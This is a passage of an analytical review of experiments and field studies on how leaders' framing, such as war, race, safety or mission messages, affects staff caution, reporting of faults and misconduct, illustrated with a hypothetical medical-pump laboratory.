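Experiments with games record what people do instead of what they say they would do. In a well-known example published in 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students at Stanford University play a prisoner's dilemma. About two-thirds cooperated when the experimenters called it the Community Game, and about one-third when they called it the Wall Street Game, although the payoffs were identical. The effect was much larger than in the experiments on news articles.

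Naming a game after a community might have made players want to cooperate more, or it might have made them expect more cooperation from the other player. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, separated these possibilities with a Community Game and a Stock Market Game. Players cooperated more under the Community label when both chose at the same time, but not when they chose in turn or when only one of them could choose. A label that made people want to cooperate should have worked in all three cases. Since it worked only when both players had to choose without knowing what the other would do, it probably changed their expectations.

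This helps explain why a label matters in a prisoner's dilemma, since a purely selfish player would defect whatever she expected the other player to do. Many people dislike taking advantage of someone who cooperates. In the earlier example of two laboratories, a laboratory whose rival ran its tests scored 5 by cutting its own and 4 by running them. If exploiting a careful rival bothers a director enough to reduce the 5 to 3, her payoffs become those of the coordination game, in which her choice depends on what she expects the rival to do.

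In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players unexpectedly contributed more to a common pool when the game was called Wall Street than when it was called Community. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. This again suggests that the label worked through expectations, though less conclusively than the 2012 experiment, because people who have decided to contribute may say that they expect others to do the same. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) found mixed effects of framing in similar games. Players' expectations and their general concern for others both predicted how much they contributed.

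Both players in these games see the same label. Similarly, the director's engineers all hear her speech together, though a rival laboratory does not. Suppose each engineer would report a fault if she thought her colleagues were reporting theirs, but does not want to be the only person who delays the pump. If the director calls the project a race, an engineer may conclude that the others will now let small faults pass and do the same, even if she is no more willing to take risks than before.

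### Hazards and rivals

The war experiments are hard to apply to laboratories mainly because of what the war is against. Climate change, cancer and a virus are hazards, so wanting to win generally gives people a reason to prevent harm. In a war against a rival, delay means losing, so the same reaction that made readers more concerned about the climate could make an engineer less careful.

The experiment on war and race metaphors measured urgency, perceived risk and willingness to change behaviour, and all three scores rose for climate change. Among pump engineers, the same scores could rise while the pump became more dangerous to patients. The engineers might feel an urgent need to beat the competitor, think first of the risk of losing the market, and offer to give up the three weeks of testing for the cause.

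The finding about race wording is just as hard to apply to the director's case. Participants read about a race against climate change, in which winning meant avoiding the damage, whereas the director is racing another company to sell a pump first. The race against a hazard seemed less urgent to participants than a war against it, but this doesn't show whether race talk or war talk would lead to more skipped tests when the opponent is a competitor.

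Some indirect evidence suggests that the target matters. Gaele and colleagues cite political research in which violent metaphors increased support for aggression against people outside the group and encouraged people to vote with their own side. These effects are closer to hostility between laboratories than to concern about a hazard. *War, race and sustainability* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that both metaphors can favour competition over collaboration even when the subject is climate change. If so, a laboratory that names a hazard as the enemy could still treat other laboratories as opponents.

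However, the effect on caution need not reverse. An engineer who sees her work as a war on a rival has a good reason to fix the seal if she thinks a recall would lose the market to that rival. The cancer experiments raise a different doubt, because they found less self-restraint when the enemy was a disease. War talk might therefore discourage a pause whatever the target, and naming a rival would then only add to the pressure.

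None of these experiments varied the target while keeping the metaphor the same. A researcher could do so by giving engineers the same report of one leak in forty test runs, describing the project as either a war or a race, and naming either heart failure or a competitor as the opponent. The researcher would then count how many engineers asked for the three weeks. Adding a neutral description of the project would show whether each metaphor made engineers more or less cautious, as well as how the two metaphors differed.

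Engineers also know more about their subject than most people know about climate policy. If strong prior views weaken framing effects, a director's speech should do little to change what an experienced engineer thinks about a leaking seal. She probably knows much less about how close the rival is or how badly the company would suffer from coming second. The speech may do more to change those beliefs, which could then affect whether she thinks the company can spare three weeks.

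The speaker's position could make the effect larger too. The 2024 review describes experiments in which an article about an alleged sexual assault called either the accuser or the accused a victim. Only readers who cited the label as a reason for their judgement showed a framing effect, which suggests that they took it as a hint about who deserved support. Readers have little at stake in a journalist's hints, but an engineer has reason to pay closer attention to a director's, because they may indicate how the director would respond to a request for three more weeks.

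## Experiments on what leaders tell their staff

Experiments with messages from leaders are more like the situation in the pump laboratory than experiments with news articles are. The most relevant ones concern NASA and compare a message about exploration with one about safety. Some of the participants worked for NASA.

### Near misses at NASA

These experiments built on earlier research on luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager. The manager was responsible for an unmanned spacecraft and had skipped a peer review, in which other engineers would have checked the work. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and avoided failure only by luck in the third.

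Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure. They were judging the mission's outcome more than how the manager had run it. A pump laboratory that judged this way would praise a team that avoided an accident only because a technician happened to be standing next to a seal when it burst, and would see little need to redesign the seal.

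In further studies, people who knew about earlier near misses also chose a riskier option than people who did not. Some of this could be sensible. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that 10% or 40% of leaks lead to a failed pump, which averages to 25%. If one leak then does no harm, Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, raises the chance that the lower figure is right from 50% to 60%, and the average falls to 22%. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that their participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, showing the engineer the correct figure may not make her more careful, because she may already accept it. A message that changes how dangerous the situation feels might work better.

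Dillon and Tinsley then worked with Edward Rogers of NASA and the management scholar Peter Madsen to test messages. Participants read either that NASA "pushes the frontiers of knowledge" and must tolerate risk, or that it puts safety first, and then judged the manager who had skipped the peer review. Those who read the safety message were more likely to distinguish the near miss from a success, and they judged the manager who had the near miss more critically. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) report that subtle cues about risk, accountability and the project's significance helped NASA managers and contractors, as well as business students, recognize near misses.

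The frontier message probably did not make people much more lenient, because participants in the 2008 study already treated near misses as successes. The safety message seems to account for most of the difference between the two messages' effects. Exploration talk may therefore do little harm itself but fail to correct this common mistake.

But the frontier message also asked people to tolerate risk, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration talk. Explorers can take pride in noticing what others miss, too. If NASA had described itself as that kind of explorer, participants might have treated the near miss as a discovery about the spacecraft.

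In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Rogers found that people were also better at telling near misses from successes when the project was more important, independently of the emphasis on safety. A director who explains what a project is for makes its importance more obvious, so this is some evidence against the worry that talk of a noble purpose makes people lax. But moral licensing is about excusing one's own conduct, and these participants were judging someone else's.

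The same article also analyses reports of anomalies on unmanned NASA flights, which BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) dates to 1989 to 2010. NASA's *Spacecraft Orbital Anomaly Report (SOAR) System* defines an anomaly as a "departure from normal operation", so a fault can count even if the mission survives it. Staff reported near misses at a higher rate when the safety climate was stronger and when a project's stakes were higher, and the two factors reinforced each other. The space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, launched during a period of low near-miss reporting.

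These reports are valuable because they came from people with careers at NASA, but nobody assigned the safety climate at random. When leaders stress safety, schedules may also be looser, reporting rules stricter, or an accident recent. Any of these could increase reporting regardless of what leaders say. A high-stakes mission probably also has more engineers watching its data. The experiments rule out such explanations, so the agreement between the two kinds of evidence is more convincing than either alone. Even so, the experiments show that a message can change how people see a near miss, but they don't show that it can make people delay a launch. Madsen told BYU News that leaders have to back up their talk of safety, because employees notice what managers really value.

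### Chief executives who declare war

The experiments on climate change and cancer all involved a war on a hazard. *Them's Fightin' Words* (Gubler, Kalmoe and Wood, 2015) tested the language of war against a business rival, in two experiments with a total of 269 participants. BYU News reprints the central passage in *CEOs who use violent rhetoric cut themselves off at the knees*. A chief executive is "declaring war on the competition", wants staff to "fight for every customer" and offers the ten best salespeople a holiday in Hawaii. The milder version replaces the war with an all-out effort, fighting with competing, and the battle with a competition. Both versions offer the same prize and tell staff to do whatever it takes.

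Participants in the first experiment said how likely they would be to post fake negative reviews of a competitor's product. In the second, participants received an email from a manager and then decided whether to break a company rule against selling to people with credit scores below 600. Violent rhetoric made people more willing to behave unethically when it came from a rival's chief executive, but less willing when it came from their own.

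The milder message also urged staff to compete as hard as they could, so the result shows only how war talk compares with ordinary competitive talk, not that war talk is good for ethics. Staff might have behaved better still if the chief executive had said nothing about rivals.

According to CFA Institute's *Them's Fightin' Words* (2016), a digest of the research, violent metaphors make unethical behaviour easier to justify, but this depends on who uses them. One finding that supports this explanation is that participants who behaved worse after the rival's war talk considered their decisions no less ethical than other participants considered theirs. However, people often defend a choice after making it, so the finding doesn't show that the justification came first.

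The explanation also fits the rival's rhetoric better than the boss's. When a rival declares war, retaliating can feel like self-defence. Employees whose own boss declares war don't have that excuse, but its absence would explain only why their behaviour didn't get worse, and it improved. Perhaps they disliked the boss's language and wanted to distance themselves from it. Perhaps they associated war with discipline, though that explains obeying a rule about credit scores better than it explains posting fewer fake reviews of a rival.

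Hostility doesn't explain the pattern either. In later experiments, reported in *Violence, Aggression, and Ethics* (Gubler, Herrick and colleagues, 2018), exposure to human violence made people more hostile, which led to more unethical business behaviour. If violent metaphors worked the same way, they should have made people behave worse whichever chief executive used them.

A simpler possibility is that people infer from a rival's declaration of war what the rival is likely to do. The name of a game appears to affect how people play partly by changing what they expect of each other, and the declaration could work similarly. Someone who hears a rival declare war may expect fake reviews from the rival's staff and decide to reply in kind, but a declaration by their own boss gives them no such warning. A researcher could test this by telling some participants that the rival's staff had kept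 to the rules despite the speech. If those participants still posted fake reviews, it would not be because they expected the rival's staff to do the same.

The samples were also small. If participants were split evenly, each experiment had about 135 people, with about 67 receiving each version of the message. With groups of that size, only differences of about half a standard deviation or more can be detected reliably. Dividing the groups again by the source of the message raises that threshold. The result for participants' own chief executive was unexpected, so it especially needs replicating.

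If the results hold up, the director of the pump laboratory could call for war on the rival and see no decline in her own engineers' standards, while engineers at the rival company read the speech in the press and start to cut corners. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a more hostile follower makes the leader less safe too. BYU Marriott's *Politicians Divide Parties with Violent Speech* (2017) reports that the experimenters found a comparable split in politics, where politicians who talk of fights and battles excite their own supporters but also polarise people on the other side. However, the experiments tested dishonesty, and engineers may not respond to war talk in the same way. Inventing a bad review is obviously dishonest, while leaving a seal for later can look like reasonable engineering judgement.

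### Prompting loyalty or fairness

Describing research as a war may discourage people from reporting wrongdoing by appealing to their loyalty. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) tested whether thinking about loyalty makes people less willing to report wrongdoing. Online participants wrote short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. They then imagined seeing someone commit each of seven offences, from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, and rated how likely they would be to report the offender.

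Waytz and colleagues repeated the experiment but presented the essay and the questions as two separate studies, to make the purpose harder to guess. In another experiment, participants wrote about fairness or loyalty among online workers and then saw careless work supposedly done by a previous participant. They rated whether that person had broken the rules and should lose access to future studies. The table shows average willingness to report on a scale from 1 to 7.

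| Experiment | Participants | After fairness essay | After loyalty essay | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined offences | 142 | 4.98 | 4.47 | 0.47 |
| Imagined offences, with separate studies | 151 | 4.67 | 4.30 | 0.36 |
| Careless online worker | 157 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 0.37 |

These effects are moderate, several times larger than most in the metaphor experiments. They were strongest for people close to the participant. In the first experiment, willingness to report a family member averaged 4.44 after the fairness essay and 3.56 after the loyalty essay. For a stranger, the averages were 5.48 and 5.37, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Engineers who have worked together for years are more like friends than strangers, so an appeal to loyalty could matter more in a laboratory than among people who have never met.

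People's memories fit the same pattern. Waytz and colleagues asked another 135 people to recall a time when they had, or had not, reported someone they knew. Those who had reported someone rated the influence of fairness on their decision at 7.98 out of 10 and of loyalty at 4.72. Those who had kept quiet rated fairness at 4.51 and loyalty at 7.55. But people who stayed silent about a colleague might prefer to remember acting out of loyalty even if they acted out of fear or indifference.

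The experiments had no neutral essay, so thinking about loyalty may have discouraged reporting, or thinking about fairness may have encouraged it. A director would want to know which before rewriting her speeches. Writing an argument for loyalty also takes more thought than half listening to a staff meeting. In a newspaper article about their research, Waytz and colleagues accept that a five-minute writing task will not make contractors leak confidential information, but they suggest that organisations could encourage reporting by emphasising fairness in mission statements or by describing a report as loyalty to the greater good.

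Later research supports this second suggestion. *Conflicting Loyalties* (van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) notes that a would-be whistleblower can be loyal to both colleagues and society. Its three studies, with 929 participants in total, found that people who think about a situation more abstractly are more likely to report, particularly when loyalty is on their minds. The proposed reason is that abstract thinking draws attention to larger groups, such as humanity, while concrete thinking draws attention to close colleagues. Mission framing could therefore help if it makes engineers think of everyone with heart failure, but the director would undo some of that effect by adding that nobody should let the team down.

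### Better plans but no more dissent

In her 2016 dissertation, *Framing Leader Messages for Highly Reliable Organizing*, Mumpower tested whether a leader's choice of words makes followers more willing to dissent. She drew on research into high-reliability organisations, such as firefighting crews and nuclear power plants, which face a constant threat of disaster and usually avoid it. Researchers in this field credit these organisations' success partly to mindfulness, meaning close attention to the situation and to different ways of seeing it. Mumpower wanted to know whether a leader's message could produce this attention.

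Her first experiment involved 197 working adults in the US Army. Each read one of four leader messages and then planned for a scenario. The messages differed in how heavily they used framing language, how much they encouraged mindfulness, and how optimistic they were. None of these differences significantly affected how mindful participants felt, how well they planned or how willing they were to voice dissent.

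The second experiment involved 481 adults from the general workforce. Participants thought of more contingencies, meaning things that could go wrong or change, after a message rich in framing and mindfulness than after an optimistic one. The contingencies were also of higher quality after a mindfulness message than after an optimistic one, and higher still when the mindfulness message was full of metaphors than when it had few or none. Willingness to dissent again did not differ significantly between the groups.

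The optimism result is a warning for laboratories, because speeches about races and frontiers are often optimistic. A director who tells her staff that a pump will be a triumph may get a shorter list of ways it could fail. The metaphors may have helped here because they supported a call for alertness, whereas a race metaphor usually supports a call for speed.

The Army experiment may have been too small to find an effect on dissent. Four equal groups would have had about 49 people each, enough to detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation. The second experiment, even with four groups of about 120, had a good chance of detecting an effect as large as those of the essays on fairness and loyalty. It could have missed a smaller effect, but Mumpower's results make it unlikely that one well-worded message from a leader greatly changes people's readiness to disagree.

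Thinking of problems and speaking up about them may require different things. An engineer can list more ways for a seal to fail after reading a single message, because the task needs only attention. But to object to a launch date, she has to believe the director will tolerate the objection, and she will probably judge that by how the director treated the last person who objected.

The Army participants also planned better than the general workers, whichever message they read. Mumpower infers that the Army had already made careful planning routine. Soldiers and other workers differ in many ways, so the comparison can't confirm her explanation. If she is right, a new slogan should have the least effect on staff who already have good habits.

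### From vignettes to real reports

Most of these experiments use vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary situations), so participants have little at stake. The best evidence on how much this matters is *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019), which analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. The employees said how likely they would be to report wrongdoing in imaginary cases and whether they had reported any real cases in the past year.

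Of the employees in the analysis, 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency. Among them, 1,764 had told someone with authority to act, such as a supervisor, an inspector or a member of Congress, and 1,312 had told nobody. Most of the rest had told only people such as friends or coworkers.

In both imaginary and real cases, employees who cared more about people outside their own group were more likely to report wrongdoing, and those who worried more about harming their organisation or their relationships with coworkers were less likely to. The odds of a real report rose by about 32% with each additional point on the survey's scale for concern for others, and fell by about 12% with each point on the scale for loyalty. This supports the experiments of Waytz and colleagues, although the effect of loyalty became marginal once Dungan and colleagues accounted for how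 frequent and costly the wrongdoing was.

Employees who feared reprisal were less willing to report imaginary wrongdoing, but this fear did not significantly predict who had reported real wrongdoing. Employees who saw their organisation as fair were more likely to have reported a real case, but their answers about imaginary cases were not significantly different. Vignettes can therefore mislead a director about which part of her speech or management most needs to change. People also overstate how willing they would be to report wrongdoing. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 9.4% of participants reported it when they had the chance.

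Employees in the survey described their motives after the events, and some may have adjusted them to fit what they had done. Dungan and colleagues addressed this weakness with a smaller, more controlled study of American workers, in which moral concerns again predicted whistleblowing.

The survey results also cast doubt on the prediction that war talk, by appealing to loyalty, mainly reduces reports to outsiders. Loyalty affected whether people reported at all, but only organisational factors predicted whether they reported inside or outside their agency. Of the 1,764 who reported, all but 87 had told someone inside. If appeals to loyalty reduce reporting, the director may receive fewer reports before outsiders do.

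Most vignettes also leave out a difficulty that real staff face. In the survey, employees were less likely to have reported real wrongdoing if they worried that they lacked proof or that the problem wasn't serious enough. Participants who read about a stabbing or a theft have no such doubts. The pump engineer has seen a seal leak once in forty test runs and may be unsure whether it signals a problem. The NASA experiments come closer to her situation because participants had to decide whether a lucky escape was a warning. If a safety message helps her see the leak as a warning, she may mention it even if the message doesn't make her braver.

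## Trials and field studies in working organisations

A few researchers have studied leaders' messages in workplaces. The strongest trial took place in a factory and concerned ordinary conversations about safety and speed.

### Daily talk in a factory

Zohar and Polachek worked with a company that builds steel and aluminium sections for large metal structures. Its manufacturing division had 364 workers in 26 teams, each with its own supervisor. The researchers randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback, and the other 13 received none. One supervisor picked for feedback was about to retire and declined, so a randomly selected control team took his team's place.

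Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times of day and asked about their last conversation with the supervisor. Workers rated how important the supervisor had seemed to consider safety, speed and teamwork, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Each supervisor in the feedback group then saw his team's average ratings on a bar chart, compared them with the average for other supervisors, and chose a target for each bar. The graduate students who ran this 30- to 45-minute session did not suggest targets. The supervisors had a second session six weeks later, after another round of calls.

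| Measure | Scale | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in supervisor's talk | 1–3 | 1.84 to 2.78 | 1.68 to 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in supervisor's talk | 1–3 | 2.27 to 1.41 | 2.38 to 2.32 |
| Safety climate | 1–5 | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 |
| Workers' own safety behaviour | 1–5 | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 |
| Workload | 1–5 | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 |
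| Safety audit | 1–10 | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 |

The first two rows compare the two rounds of calls, so those changes followed a single feedback session. The other rows compare measurements taken six to eight weeks before the 12-week programme with measurements taken six to eight weeks after it. Safety climate improved by about half a point (roughly 0.7 standard deviations) more in the feedback group than in the control group. This effect is larger than the effects of the essays on fairness and loyalty, and far larger than those of most metaphors.

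The audit scores are the most convincing result because they don't depend on what workers said. Two outside safety consultants toured the plant and rated hazards that the teams controlled, such as fire risks and the handling of materials. They did not know which teams' supervisors had received feedback, or what the study was about. The scores rose by 1.78 points in the feedback group and fell slightly in the control group.

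These results did not come from a new slogan. The company already had a formal safety policy, and the manufacturing manager had told all supervisors, including those in the control group, that the project aimed to bring daily practice closer to that policy. The control teams' safety climate barely changed after that announcement, although their workers reported behaving somewhat more safely.

The feedback changed how supervisors ranked safety and speed in everyday conversation. Zohar and Polachek contrast a supervisor who talks about output and adds a general reminder to work safely with one who brings up the particular safety rule that matters for the production problem under discussion. Only the second supervisor tells workers what to do when the rule would slow them down, and after many such conversations they can predict what the supervisor will reward. The fall in the speed ratings suggests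 that supervisors did more than add reminders, since reminders alone would probably not have lowered them.

At the pump laboratory, the equivalent would be a team leader who discusses the leaking seal and the delivery date together, says which matters more, and gives the same answer the following week. A director who tells a staff meeting that the company is at war with heart failure has not said whether the seal or the delivery date matters more.

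The trial can't show that talk alone made workers safer. Workers in the feedback teams also reported a lighter workload, so their supervisors may have relaxed production targets as well as talking about them less. Zohar and Polachek did not measure output, so it is unknown whether the extra safety slowed production. The feedback also covered teamwork, and workers in those teams reported better communication afterwards, which may itself have made them safer. The published ratings for talk about teamwork also contain an error, since they start at 0.77 in the feedback group, which is impossible on a scale that begins at 1.

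It is also unclear how long the improvement lasted. The researchers planned to measure again after a year but had to cancel when the company changed owners. From casual conversations with participants, they got the impression that the effect had lasted for at least some people. A supervisor who has just seen his own bar chart may try harder for a few months and then return to his old habits, particularly when orders pile up.

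### Safety climate, injuries and zero-harm slogans

The factory trial measured hazards, not injuries. Evidence on injuries comes mostly from studies that compare workplaces with better and worse safety climates. Zohar and Polachek cite several meta-analyses in which safety climate predicts injuries at least as well as any other known indicator, including unguarded physical hazards. In one, *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian, Bradley, Wallace and Burke found that the work group's safety climate was more closely associated with accidents and injuries than the other factors they compared, including workers' personalities and attitudes.

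Causation could also run the other way, because workers who have seen a colleague get hurt may decide that management doesn't care about safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), another meta-analysis, by Beus, Payne and colleagues, found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. The factory trial avoids this problem because random assignment determined which supervisors received feedback. Together, the trial and the meta-analyses make it likely that supervisors who consistently put safety first prevent some injuries, though probably fewer than the correlations suggest.

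Many large British construction companies run safety programmes under slogans such as "Zero Harm", which commit them to eliminating accidents. In *UK Construction Safety: A Zero Paradox?* (2017), Sherratt and Dainty compared deaths and serious injuries at large contractors with and without such programmes. Workers on projects with a zero policy appeared slightly more likely to suffer a serious accident.

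This is weak evidence that the slogans cause harm. Deaths are so rare that a few accidents can change the comparison, some contractors take on more dangerous projects than others, and a company may adopt a zero target because it has had a bad year. But if the slogans prevented many serious accidents, companies that use them should have had a noticeably better record, unless their work was much more dangerous.

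A zero target might even make it harder to learn about hazards. A worker who reports a cut hand ends the site's run of days without an accident, and colleagues may prefer that he keep quiet. An engineer at a laboratory that promises "zero failures" could hesitate to call the leak a failure. The slogan also doesn't help her choose between the tests and the deadline, a choice the factory supervisors learned to talk about.

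### How surgeons presented a new operation

Speaking up mattered directly to patients' safety in Edmondson's study of 16 cardiac surgery departments. In the late 1990s, these departments adopted equipment for operating on the heart through a small cut between the ribs. In the usual operation, surgeons split the breastbone and block the aorta, the body's main artery, with a clamp they can see. In the new one, they block the aorta by threading a tiny balloon into it and inflating it. They can't see or feel the balloon, so they depend on the anaesthesiologist, the nurses and the technician who runs the heart-lung machine to watch the monitors and say immediately if the balloon moves.

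All the departments used the same technology and sent a team to the same three-day training course, which makes it easier to see what the surgeons contributed. Edmondson described four departments in detail, using invented names.

| Hospital | Purpose as the team understood it | What a nurse reported about speaking up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea | To show leading-edge capability | Nurses must raise a possible problem, but choose their moment | Abandoned |
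| Decorum | To keep up with other hospitals | People are afraid, and she might whisper to the anaesthesiologist | Abandoned |
| Janus | To help patients | She is very comfortable speaking up | Adopted |
| Mountain | To empower the team and achieve ambitious goals | Everybody contributes in an open environment | Adopted |

The cases favour talk of patients over talk of rivals less clearly than the table seems to show. Janus's surgeon spoke mostly about patients but sometimes about wanting the hospital to be a leading cardiac centre, so some competitive ambition did not stop nurses from speaking up. At Mountain, people described a purpose that was as much about what a team could achieve as about patients. At Chelsea, nobody had given the team a reason for the change. The surgeon had already done 60 of these operations elsewhere and considered the technique fairly easy, and his staff assumed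 that the project was for his benefit.

Competition did not make Decorum reckless either. Its surgeon called the new operation "a marketing thing" and kept splitting the breastbone, though with a smaller cut than usual. One technician thought this was safer for patients, while a nurse attributed it to habit. The department wanted to say it offered the new operation, and could do so while changing very little. A race to announce something may therefore encourage superficial adoption more than it encourages danger.

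The surgeons at Janus and Mountain were more alike in how they treated other people than in what they said the project was for. Janus's surgeon let senior staff in each profession choose team members for their skill, and he talked everyone through the procedure. Mountain's surgeon said he had to become "a partner, not a dictator" and change what he was doing when someone else suggested it. He often wore a head camera so that others could see what he saw. Chelsea's surgeon did not use one, and a nurse there complained that she could not see whether an artery was bleeding.

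The pattern also appeared across the wider group of hospitals. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Disrupted Routines*, a 2001 article by Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, the researchers carried out 165 interviews and ranked the hospitals using data on 669 operations. They compared the seven hospitals that had adopted the technique most successfully with the seven least successful. Team members felt safe to speak in all seven of the most successful hospitals and in two of the least successful. In six of the most successful hospitals, members recalled the surgeon saying he needed to hear from them.

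Edmondson (2003), in *Speaking Up in the Operating Room*, analysed what leaders did to make people comfortable raising observations and questions. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, ease of speaking up had rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.47 with successful adoption. A rank correlation of 1 means the hospitals came in the same order on both measures, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The surgeon's coaching of the team correlated at 0.70 with ease of speaking up.

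Edmondson separated this coaching into two parts. Surgeons could give a reason for the change, such as the benefit to patients, which makes people willing to put in effort. They could also play down differences in power by admitting their own mistakes or asking for other people's views, which makes it safer to object. A surgeon could do either without the other. War, race and exploration metaphors mainly supply reasons, so on this account a director could use one to inspire her engineers and still leave them afraid to mention the leak.

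Leaders can make it safer to admit mistakes without saying anything. During one operation, a nurse dropped a vein that the surgeon had just removed from the patient to use as a graft. The surgeon said nothing and went back for another. Staff across the hospital retold the story to the interviewers. They had learned more from his silence about what happens to people who make mistakes than they could have from a statement that the hospital welcomes honesty.

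The study can't establish that the surgeons' behaviour caused either the openness or the success, because those who spoke of partnership may already have been better teachers or had more capable teams. Success could also have improved the mood and led nurses to speak more favourably of the surgeon, while repeated failures may have made a surgeon harder to approach. Because the interviews supplied evidence about both the coaching and the ease of speaking up, a nurse's general opinion of the surgeon could have affected both accounts and made their correlation look stronger.

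The sample was also very small. With only sixteen hospitals, a correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. The 2001 article described its sample as too small for quantitative tests and its ideas as speculative, and Edmondson presented the later correlations as a check on whether her account was plausible. The study also measured success by how well departments adopted the technique, not by how many patients came to harm, and abandoning a difficult operation might sometimes be a department's safest decision.

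A fifth hospital, which Edmondson calls Regional Heart Center, allows a comparison between two periods of one surgeon's work. He first treated the equipment as a few new components and operated with whichever staff were on duty. The first six operations were unexpectedly difficult. He then redefined the operation as a team task and brought back the people who had attended the training, and the next 15 went much more smoothly. The new description helps to explain why he changed the staffing, but the improvement may have come from the trained team or from practice, and might have followed even if he had changed only the rota.

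### A social purpose and cheating by paid workers

Two groups of researchers have tested mission framing on people who thought they were doing an ordinary job, and their results appear to conflict. Both groups hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people small sums for short tasks, and gave them a chance to cheat.

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2017) paid workers $1.20 to type out ten images of short German texts. Workers received a tenth of the money in advance, for accepting the job. They could skip an image without losing pay by reporting that it was unreadable, although nine images in ten were easy to read. A worker could therefore cheat by taking the advance and leaving, or by reporting that a clear image was unreadable.

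Some workers learned that the company supported education for poor children and donated the equivalent of 5% of its wage bill to UNICEF. Others also learned that it did so "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". The table includes only workers who accepted the job.

| Message | Workers | Cheated in either way | Falsely called an image unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 502 | 20.9% | 5.6% |
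| Company donates | 507 | 24.7% | 7.3% |
| Company donates on workers' behalf | 505 | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| Company donates, shown before workers accepted | 500 | 22.6% | 7.6% |

In List and Momeni's second and third groups combined, 25.9% of workers cheated, compared with 20.9% of those who saw no message. This is the 24% relative increase reported in the abstract of the published version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. List and Momeni attribute the increase to moral licensing, since workers could share the credit for the donation.

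Only the donation message that credited the workers significantly increased cheating, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of the message about the company's own donation. The company message did not significantly increase cheating, whether workers saw it before or after accepting the job. The extra cheating was fairly mild. People who cheated after a donation message did so on an average of 6.6 images, compared with 7.4 for cheats who saw no message, and workers made about as many typing errors in every group.

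Resentment could explain the result just as well as moral licensing. Someone who earns $1.20 for about 20 minutes of dull typing and then learns that the company gives money away may think it should have paid its workers more. Learning that the donation was made in their name might annoy them further. Both explanations predict the most cheating in the third group, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

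Burbano and Chiles ran two experiments that point the other way. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (2018), they hired 697 workers to phone five numbers for a fictional eyewear company and leave a voicemail if nobody answered. They secretly owned all five numbers and made sure nobody answered, so they could count the voicemails that workers claimed to have left but hadn't. They also knew that anyone who claimed a bonus for a completed survey had invented the answers.

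Half the workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for each pair it sold. The rest read that customers got a second pair free. On average, workers falsely reported 2.5 of their five voicemails. The charitable message reduced this by 0.37 voicemails, and by 0.65 among workers who had not signed a pledge to be honest. It had no effect on false bonus claims, which involved making up an entire interview. Perhaps a good cause makes people too embarrassed to tell small lies but does little to stop those willing to tell larger ones.

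A survey of about 200 full-time employees suggested why the message might help. Those who believed that a charitable employer was doing good expected to feel worse about lying to it, and said they were less likely to lie. Those who did not believe it said they were more likely to lie than people whose employer made no charitable claim. This matters for leaders whose staff have become cynical, although people who already intended to lie may have persuaded themselves to think badly of the employer.

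*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) reports the larger experiment, in which 3,907 workers had to enter information on five websites secretly run by the researchers. Some workers read that the employer valued honesty and fairness, some read that it gave 5% of its profits to the community and the environment, and some read neither message. Among workers who were not warned about checks on their work, 22.0% of those who read neither message skipped at least one website, compared with 20.4% of those who read the message about honesty and 18.8% of those who read the message about donations.

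Those differences are not statistically significant without adjustment. They become significant when Burbano and Chiles adjust for workers' characteristics and time spent on the job, but adjusting for time is questionable because skipping websites makes the job shorter. The results are also stronger without the tenth of workers who spent the least time on the page where the message appeared. But that page was shorter for people who received no message, so leaving those workers out may have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

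The designs differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results. In one version of List and Momeni's experiment, workers could share the credit for the donation, whereas Burbano and Chiles always described the good deed as the company's. Burbano and Chiles argue that this is the important difference, and their own data offer some support. Workers who said they volunteered or donated more were about three percentage points more likely to skip a website and four points more likely to claim a false bonus. The pattern held when 1,956 of them answered the same questions four months later for what looked like a different employer. However, people who cheat may also exaggerate their charity.

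The comparisons differ too. List and Momeni compared a charitable message with no message, while the eyewear experiment compared one with a sales offer that took about as long to read. The tasks also tempt workers to tell different lies. A worker can half believe that a crumpled page of German is unreadable, but not that they left a voicemail when they didn't. If a sense of having done good mainly helps people excuse doubtful cases, it should affect the German texts more than the phone calls. A seal that leaked once in forty runs is closer to the German texts because it also leaves room for doubt.

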